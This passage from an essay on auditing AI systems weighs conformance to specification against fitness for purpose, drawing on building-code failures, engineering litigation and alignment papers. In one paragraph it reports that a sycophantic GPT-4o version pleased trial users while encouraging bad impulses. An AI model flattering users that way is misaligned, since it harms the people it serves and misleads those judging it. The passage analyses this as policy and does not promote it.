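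In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) defend "conformance-driven validation" for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. The method partly checks conformance to specification and partly checks fitness for purpose, which engineers normally assess separately. Testers compare the whole vehicle's behaviour with explicit requirements, instead of measuring how accurately its AI model recognises objects. They take some tests from traffic rules and others from reports of real accidents. If a test exposes a false assumption or a missing rule, engineers revise the specification.

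This is a much better kind of conformance than matching a fixed document, because a failed test can be evidence of a fault in the document as well as in the vehicle. Somebody still has to recognise the failure, though, and accident reports would probably leave out a robotaxi that delayed an ambulance without hitting anything. Zheng and colleagues are also setting out a research agenda and have not yet shown that the full method works.

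### Why conformance alone is too little

Even a perfect conformance check would have missed many of the failures described so far, from FDA's design-related recalls to Mid Staffordshire and the Oxford trial. In each case, the documents left out something important, and people discovered the omission by looking at what happened to users.

An auditor who promises fitness for purpose has to look for such omissions. But purposes are vague. People can honestly disagree about what counts as "safe", "helpful" or "adequate", and whoever settles the disagreement gains power over the developer. A strict auditor could block a useful product because of a personal preference, and a lenient one could approve nearly anything.

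New Zealand's building rules show how badly this can go. In the early 1990s, the country replaced detailed construction rules with a code that stated what a building had to achieve. Walls and roofs, for example, had to adequately resist moisture from outside. Builders could follow an officially approved method or propose their own, and a council or a private certifier only had to be satisfied on reasonable grounds that the result would meet the code. Private certifiers competed for builders' business.

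Many builders put up houses with plaster-like cladding, small eaves and no drained gap behind the outer wall. Water got in and couldn't get out, and the timber frames rotted. In 2009, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes (range 22,000 to 89,000) and would cost NZ$11.3 billion in total.

The code's aim of keeping walls dry was sensible, but the word "adequately" gave certifiers little to measure. Rot could also take years to appear, by which time the builder might have gone out of business. Peter May, an American political scientist who studied the episode, blamed weak accountability in particular. An AI developer could exploit a vague rule in the same way if it chose its own assessor and harm took years to emerge.

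Vague rules were only part of the problem. In the late 1990s, an approved standard allowed wall frames of untreated pine, which rotted much faster once wet, so builders who followed it made the damage worse. Vancouver also had thousands of leaking apartments then, under a more prescriptive code. Neither kind of rule was enough where builders adopted new designs before anyone had checked how the walls performed in rain.

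New Zealand kept its purpose-based code but added more specific approved methods, including drained gaps behind cladding in riskier designs. It also brought back treated timber and introduced licences for builders and accreditation for the councils that approved their work.

### Whose purpose counts?

The people affected by an AI system may want incompatible things from it, whereas a homeowner and a builder at least agree that a house should be dry. An employer may want a hiring tool that produces a shortlist quickly, while applicants want somebody to consider them properly and the public wants an end to discrimination. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes an AI system's direct alignment with its operator's goals from its social alignment with the goals of society. A hiring tool with only direct alignment could satisfy the employer and harm everyone else.

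The paper gives two reasons why a system may fail society. Its operator may break existing social norms, or the norms may not yet cover a new kind of harm. A conformance audit can detect the first problem where the norms are written into law, but not the second, because there is no rule to compare the system with.

Averaging everyone's preferences is not a good solution either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. Most users would say they would enjoy it, but that does not settle whether a company should offer it, because averaging would obscure the writers' claims. The paper proposes aligning each system with norms suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. For copyrighted stories, this could mean giving the copyright holders a veto.

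They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should admit that it doesn't know everything about the user's preferences, leave hard choices to the user, respect the user's values without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people directly. These norms help with a problem that user ratings can't solve. People in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so it was fit for purpose by their immediate preferences. But it failed as an assistant, because a good assistant doesn't encourage somebody to act on a bad impulse.

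The idea also makes an assessor's job more manageable. An assessor of the clinic's triage app can start with what patients and doctors expect of a triage nurse, without needing a theory of human welfare. They expect the nurse to send a patient with a suspected heart attack to hospital, even if the patient would rather hear that it is indigestion.

But roles don't settle everything. People disagree about how a recruiter should treat a career gap, and a general-purpose chatbot may act as a tutor, a programmer and a confidant in one afternoon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own version. Where it could harm others, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. They would also accept hypothetical agreement to norms, which makes negotiation easier but gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides what people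 would have agreed to. Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether such negotiation would produce usable norms.

Advocates of formal proof also have to answer this question. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation. Ammann's programme lists how to do this fairly among its open research problems. Once people negotiate a norm, somebody still has to write it down, and the written version may leave out something they cared about. The role-based approach therefore improves the specification but doesn't remove the need to check it.

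### Promising both

A regime can promise both conformance and fitness for purpose if it treats conformance as necessary but not sufficient evidence of fitness. Conformance is necessary partly because a trial with patients shows only that one version of an app helped them. An assessor needs a conformance check to establish that the clinic is using that version, with the same instructions and safeguards.

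The assessor would also judge the specification itself, using evidence from users, incident reports and the people affected. The remedy would depend on both findings.

| | The system meets people's needs | The system doesn't meet people's needs |
|---|---|---|
| It conforms | Keep using it, and watch for changes in how people use it | Correct the specification, as with J101 or MCAS |
| It doesn't conform | Find out why, and correct either the system or the rule, as when models explained CPR although the wording discouraged it | Correct the system first, as with PIP's silicone, then check the specification |

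An assessor who reported only "pass" or "fail" would hide these differences. Under the Illinois law, a weak safety framework isn't a breach by itself. Under a combined regime, the auditor would report on both the framework and the developer's compliance with it, and a seriously inadequate framework would count as a failure even if the developer followed it.

Robin Rigg suggests how to divide responsibility. The developer, which designs the system and profits from it, would promise a stated result for stated uses. For example, it could promise that the triage app and its nurse together miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The auditor would promise reasonable skill and care, including a duty to question the specification. A regulator would have to write that duty down, since the PIP ruling showed that courts might not infer it from the audit's purpose.

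Fixed limits on the auditor's discretion would make the regime fairer to developers. The auditor would have to give reasons and evidence for rejecting a specification, such as a trial in which patients misunderstood the app, and the developer could appeal. The assessment would still be less predictable than a gauge or a checklist, and it would cost more. A regulator could therefore reserve the full assessment for systems that can do serious harm, and rely on conformance checks and ordinary consumer law for low-risk tools, such as one that sorts holiday photographs.

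Companies would also try to avoid promising results. After the Robin Rigg judgment, CMS suggested that contractors could add a clause saying that nothing in a technical schedule requires more than reasonable skill and care. If developers could add similar clauses, the promise of fitness would soon disappear from most contracts. A regulator would have to forbid them for high-risk uses and accept that some developers would charge more or leave the market.

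No developer can honestly promise that a general-purpose model is fit for everything people might try. A developer could promise that the model will work for the uses it advertises and meet published safety limits in all uses. For catastrophic risks, assessors can't wait for real accidents to show whether the limits are strict enough, so they have to judge from the developer's argument and tests, as METR did with Anthropic's.

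The regime also needs rules for changing a specification, because a developer that could lower its standards after every failed test would always pass. The developer would record each change and the evidence for it, and an outsider would have to approve any change that weakened a protection. An assessor who learns of an error in a specification also has to reassess every system that passed under the old version, because correcting the specification doesn't correct those systems. At Robin Rigg, the foundations were already in place when J101's publisher found the mistake.
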